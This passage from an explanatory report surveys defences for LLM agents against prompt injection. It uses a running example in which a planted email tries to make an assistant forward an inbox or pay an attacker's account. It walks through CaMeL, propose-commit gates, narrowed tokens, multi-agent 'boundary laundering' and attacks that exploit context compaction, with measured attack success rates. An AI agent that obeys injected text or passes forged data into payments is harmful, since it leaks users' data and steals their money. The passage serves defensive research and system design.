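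Under this rule, Tom's assistant has only a stranger's rights once it has read the attacker's email. It can't pay the attacker or forward the inbox, however persuasive the email is. But the roofer is an outsider too, so reading the genuine invoice also removes the assistant's right to pay it. Tom gets his summary and has to make the payment himself. If the summary gives the attacker's bank account as the roofer's, he may still pay the wrong person.

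Taken literally, the rule would even require a separate model for each message, because a stranger has no right to see Tom's other emails. A component with more rights would then have to combine the results. The rule would have stopped EchoLeak, but Copilot would also have lost access to the employee's files whenever its search turned up an outside email. David C offers the rule as a design principle and doesn't measure how much work an agent can still do under it. It restricts an agent least when the job is narrow, such as only sorting incoming mail into categories.

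### Six design patterns

An agent can keep more of its usefulness if it decides what to do before it reads anything untrusted. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, most of which use this idea. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The table applies each design to Tom's request.

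| Pattern | How it works | Result for Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Can start a payment to an account already on file; can't summarise email |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | No forwarding, but the attacker's email can change the account number and the summary |
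| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The attacker's email affects only the answer about itself, but can pass as an invoice |
| Dual model | A model with tools never sees the emails; a model without tools reads them and returns placeholders | No forwarding, but a placeholder may contain the attacker's account |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task before anything reads the emails | No forwarding, but the program may pay the attacker's account |
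| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt once it has turned it into a query | No protection, because this pattern guards against malicious prompts from users |

Most of the patterns stop the forwarding but don't protect the account number. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this in their case study of an email assistant. A fixed plan protects the choice and order of actions, but untrusted text can still influence a message's recipients and contents. For example, an attacker could get confidential information into a reply as invisible characters.

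They expect a fixed plan to reduce an email assistant's usefulness only a little, because an email's content seldom needs to change which actions the assistant takes. The loss is greater for other agents, such as one that answers questions from a database and can no longer look at a result and decide whether it needs another query. A fixed plan can also be too loose. An assistant committed only to finding and moving files could still move sensitive ones to a public drive. They base these judgements on ten case studies and did not measure the loss of usefulness.

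### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, 2025) is a working implementation of the code-then-execute pattern. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. A *planner*, a language model that sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, writes a Python program. A second, *quarantined* model reads the untrusted material and has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a security policy before each tool call.

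For Tom, the planner might write a program with these steps:

1. Fetch today's emails.
2. Have the quarantined model summarise them.
3. Have the quarantined model find the roofer's invoice and extract the account number and amount.
4. Pay that amount to that account.

The hidden instruction to forward the inbox fails because the program has no forwarding step and the quarantined model can't add one. The false account number is harder to stop, because the quarantined model may extract it in the third step, and the program will then pay the attacker while running exactly as written.

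This is why CaMeL tracks values. The account number carries a record that it came from an email, and a policy could refuse any payment to an account number that came from one. (CaMeL's developers call these records "capabilities", but they describe where a value came from and who may see it, so they are more like provenance labels than Hardy's references.) Such a policy stops the attack, but it also stops the genuine payment, because the roofer's account number arrived by email too. To allow only the genuine payment, the policy needs a way to tell the two apart, such as a list of known suppliers or proof of who sent each email. If Tom types the account number into his request, the planner can write it into the program, and no email can change it.

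### How CaMeL performs in tests

Several later papers compare attacks on agents with and without CaMeL. *CapLite* (2026) tests 15 small models, and *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) uses newly generated attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's developers, test multi-agent systems. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) covers attacks that supply false data instead of instructions, such as the message about the roofer's new bank.

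| Source and attack | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| *CapLite*, injected instructions | 16.9% (1,258 of 7,432) | 0.04% (3 of 7,432) |
| *The Devil is in the Context*, new attacks | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, several agents | 12.9% | 0.2% |
| *Agent Data Injection Attacks*, false data | 49.1% | 23.1% |

CaMeL stops nearly all injected instructions but only about half of the attacks with false data. In some of the false-data attacks, the attacker's text imitated the marks that separate one record from the next, so the quarantined model extracted the wrong value. In Tom's case, the attacker could make part of the email look like a separate message from the roofer. CaMeL's policies made little difference, since attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time without them. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a detector, did worse than CaMeL, recognising none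 of the 108 false-data attacks and about a third of the injected instructions.

The loss of usefulness can be large. In *CapLite*, agents under attack completed 50.2% of their tasks without a defence and 27.2% with CaMeL. CaMeL's planner has to write a correct program without seeing the data, which many small models can't do reliably. The paper's own defence, also called CapLite, is designed for such models. None of 13,935 attacks on it succeeded, but its agents completed only 29.0% of their tasks. In *The Devil is in the Context*, agents with CaMeL completed 27.5% of tasks, while another defence, PromptArmor, let through 7.5% of attacks and kept 90% of tasks working. For low-stakes work, a company might reasonably prefer PromptArmor.

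Stronger models should lose less performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models with their own extension of CaMeL, and the loss tended to shrink as models improved and was modest for the strongest ones.

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with simulated email, banking and travel tasks, understates how useful agents are under attack because it includes tasks that the attack makes impossible, however good the agent's defence. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks the agent to pay a bill after the attacker's text has replaced the bill's details in the file.

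How much the user's request leaves unspecified also affects whether an attack succeeds. For example, "Pay the roofer's invoice" leaves the assistant to find the account and the amount in whatever it reads. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks for each defence, groups AgentDojo's tasks by how fully the request specifies them. On banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time for the least specified requests, 23.2% for the middle group and 13.9% for fully specified requests.

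### Letting the model propose and a gate commit

CaMeL restricts what the planner reads. A company can instead let the model read everything, as long as it can't make changes itself. In this *propose-commit split*, the model drafts a change, and separate software that it can't bypass decides whether to apply it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for agents that run computer networks and cloud services. The paper defines each level of autonomy by the tools an agent may use to read, the tools it may use to make changes, and the checks it must pass. For example, an agent may be allowed to draft a new configuration but not to install it.

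Network engineers already have good tools for such checks. Software can test whether a proposed change would cut off part of the network, regardless of who suggested it or why. The gate can then apply the change to a small part of the system first and reverse it if something breaks.

A payment can't be tested this way, because money sent to a thief looks technically the same as money sent to a roofer. The gate needs independent information, such as the roofer's account in Tom's supplier records, to hold a payment to the attacker's account, as Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate would. Payments to new suppliers, and to those who really have changed banks, would also be held until somebody verifies their details. If that person relies on the attacker's email to update the records, the gate will approve the theft. The summary doesn't pass through the gate, so the assistant can still tell Tom that the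 roofer has changed banks, which gives him a reason to approve the new account if the gate asks him to.

Attackers can also corrupt the evidence an agent uses to form a proposal. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production*, an article about the survey, describes false system measurements that lead an agent to the wrong repair, and documents planted to make it refuse to act during an emergency. Even a gate that blocks a dangerous repair can't make the agent propose the right one.

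A gate that examines one action at a time can also miss harm that comes from combining actions, which *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes as a confused deputy problem. Tom's assistant is allowed to read his inbox and write to people outside the company, but the two together can leak the inbox. The paper proposes rules that prohibit certain combinations. The system checks these rules against everything the agent has done in the session. A rule against writing to outsiders after reading the inbox would prevent the leak, but it would also stop the assistant from answering most of Tom's mail.

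There is little evidence on how well gates work with agents in practice. Bilal and colleagues reviewed 185 sources and found comparatively strong evidence for agents that look things up and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or act on their own. They include checks from ordinary network engineering, but point out that a tool can be a sound basis for a gate even if no one has shown an agent using that gate successfully.

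### Credentials that record who is acting

Another group of remedies changes the credentials an agent carries. In OAuth Token Exchange, a standard from 2020, an agent trades one token for another to use at the next service. The new token records the chain of delegation, for example that the assistant is acting for Tom. Dantuluri and Sundi credit the standard with recording that chain and keeping tokens short-lived, but it can only partly narrow a token's permissions and does not tie the token to one holder.

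*Macaroons* and *Biscuit* tokens are better suited to narrowing authority, because any holder can add a restriction, but nobody can remove one. If Tom's token allows payments of up to £1,000, his assistant could limit it to the next ten minutes before passing it to a separate payment agent, which could not remove either limit.

The narrowest credential permits one action on one object, such as a single payment of £900 to the roofer's account. Dantuluri and Sundi describe PAuth, a system of this kind. It derives the permission from the user's request, so the receiving service can check whether a value in the call came from the task or from an injection.

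Recording both identities solves the problem when the user lacks the right to make the payment, because the payment service can check the user's own rights. It doesn't help when, as with Maria's refund, the user has that right and an outsider changes the account number. A token limited to one payment to one account would help, but only if somebody chose the account before the attacker's email could influence the choice. If the assistant reads the email before requesting the token, the token will authorize a payment to the attacker's account.

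### Delegation between agents

Each time one agent hands work to another, authority can spread further than the task requires. In a gap analysis dated 31 August 2026, Dantuluri and Sundi ask whether a system would still confine an agent if an attacker controlled everything its model wrote. They set eight requirements, including a delegation record that leads back to a person, authority that can only narrow, and decisions made outside the model.

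They checked four widely used ways of building agents against these requirements. They found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none by default, after running a scripted agent on LangGraph and inspecting the code of the other two. They judged the Model Context Protocol from its specification. It met some of the requirements, but it neither narrows authority at each hand-over nor records delegation from one agent to another. Two of the paper's tables disagree about whether the protocol partly covers key rotation, revocation and audit, so the finer grades deserve little weight. No existing standard met all eight requirements on its own.

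Actual systems may fall short of the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live servers that use the protocol. More than 40% offered tools without authentication, and all 119 servers with OAuth that the researchers tested had at least one authentication flaw.

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a *broker*, a program that issues a narrower token at each hand-over and checks every tool call. They simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker controlled an agent further down the chain. With an ordinary shared token, that agent could perform all 8,100 possible actions. With the broker, it could perform only the actions in its assigned task, an average of 1.5. The broker also rejected 200,000 forged or altered tokens, and each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second.

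The first result follows largely from the design, since a token that permits only the task can't permit anything else. The tests used no live model, so they don't measure how often a narrow token would interfere with useful work. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker blocks confused deputy attacks. It can do this when the attacker wants something outside the delegated task, such as access to Tom's inbox when the agent only has to make a payment. Unless the token also names the right account, the broker would not stop the agent from paying an invoice to the wrong one, because the payment is part of the task. Dantuluri and Sundi describe CaMeL and their broker as complementary, because CaMeL controls which data may influence an action and the broker controls what an agent may do and for whom.

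The two depend on each other when several agents work together, because CaMeL's protection doesn't automatically carry over from one agent to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2. A user asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outsider. A coordinating agent put the resulting summary into its request to the third agent, which handled messaging. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and added an email to the outsider.

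No agent had broken its own rules. The database text was untrusted for the first two agents but became trusted when it passed to the third. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. Tom would face the same danger if one agent read his email and told another which account to pay. A narrower token would limit what the payment agent could do, but its planner would still treat the attacker's words as an instruction.

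Multi-CaMeL, an extension of CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, and the receiving planner sees only the instructions. In tests, attack success fell from 0.2% with individual CaMeL agents to zero with multi-CaMeL. The tests used no security policies, so the result covers which actions the agents took but not whether the values in those actions were genuine.

### When software summarises the conversation

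The apparent author of a text can also change within a single agent. A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows long, the software has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. This is called *compaction*. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, November 2026) studies how compaction affects systems that derive an agent's permissions from the user's request.

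One such system, Progent, has a model turn the user's request into a list of permitted tool calls, which separate software enforces. Progent treats the latest message marked as the user's as the request. In all 1,108 automatic compactions that the researchers recorded, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex put the summary of the earlier conversation in that position. The summary may contain text from the user, from documents and from an attacker, and Progent then treats all of it as the user's words.

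In one example, a user asked a banking agent about spending in March. A transaction record contained an instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent blocked the payment because answering the question didn't require one. When the agent's context was compacted, the summary listed the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent then wrote a new policy from the summary, and this policy permitted one payment, to the attacker's account.

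Another experiment closely resembles Tom's case. The user gave their landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number as plain information. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When the new policy was written from the summary, it allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with GPT-4o and 59% with GPT-5.5. When either model worked from the user's own messages, the policy never allowed it. So even a user who has stated the right account isn't safe if the software loses track of who gave which account.

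Better summaries would solve only part of this. Recent models flagged the attacker's text in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept an account from an injected instruction. When the attacker wrote the account as ordinary data, they mostly didn't flag it. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any system that sees only text and has no separate record of who wrote it. Let p_L be the chance that it accepts an account from a legitimate notice, and p_A the chance that it accepts one from the attacker's imitation. Then

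p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

The right-hand side is the *total variation distance* between what the system receives in the two cases. It is 0 if the cases are indistinguishable and 1 if they are always distinguishable. If it is 0.2, a system that accepts 95% of legitimate notices must accept at least 75% of forged ones. If the imitation is perfect, the system accepts both equally often, however capable its model is. This probably also explains why CaMeL did so much worse against false data than against injected instructions.

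Fei and colleagues fix this by giving the agent and the permission system different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, but the permission system receives only the user's own messages, word for word. Software attaches a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives, using a key the agent can't read. Before Progent writes a new policy, a gate checks that every tag is genuine, that the messages are in their original order and that none is missing. The last check would detect, for example, that an attacker had removed Tom's message cancelling a payment. If any check fails, the agent gets no permissions, so an attacker can interrupt the work but can't shape the policy.

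The researchers ran 40 attacked sessions with and without this gate. With the summary in the user's place and no gate, seven of the attacker's actions succeeded and the agent completed nine tasks. With the gate, none succeeded and the agent completed 13 tasks, or 19 when the software presented the summary as a tool's result. An agent that read only the user's own messages completed 26 tasks, nearly as many as the 27 completed without compaction. However, one attack that had worked before compaction still succeeded.

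The danger depends partly on how often the system writes a policy. Progent normally writes one at the start of a session, and a later summary can't change it. Fei and colleagues had it write a new policy for each request, because the agent finished only 7 of 60 second tasks with a fixed policy, compared with 41 when the policy was rewritten. They tested the gate on replayed sessions, mostly with a small model as the agent, and haven't yet built it into a product. OpenAI made a similar but simpler change in October 2026, when it began marking summaries as the assistant's words in what it shows the model that reviews Codex's actions. Before the change, that model approved 5 of 33 harmful calls when the researchers rewrote the summary to support them, and afterward it approved none.

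CaMeL is less exposed to compaction because it doesn't take its permissions from the request in this way. The attacker's action still succeeded in 3 of 36 banking sessions after compaction.

The gate protects an account number that Tom has stated. If he asks his assistant to pay whatever account the invoice gives, his own words don't contain the account number, and the limit on text-only systems applies again. Somebody then has to authenticate the invoice. The roofer could sign it cryptographically, or Tom could call the roofer on a phone number he already had.
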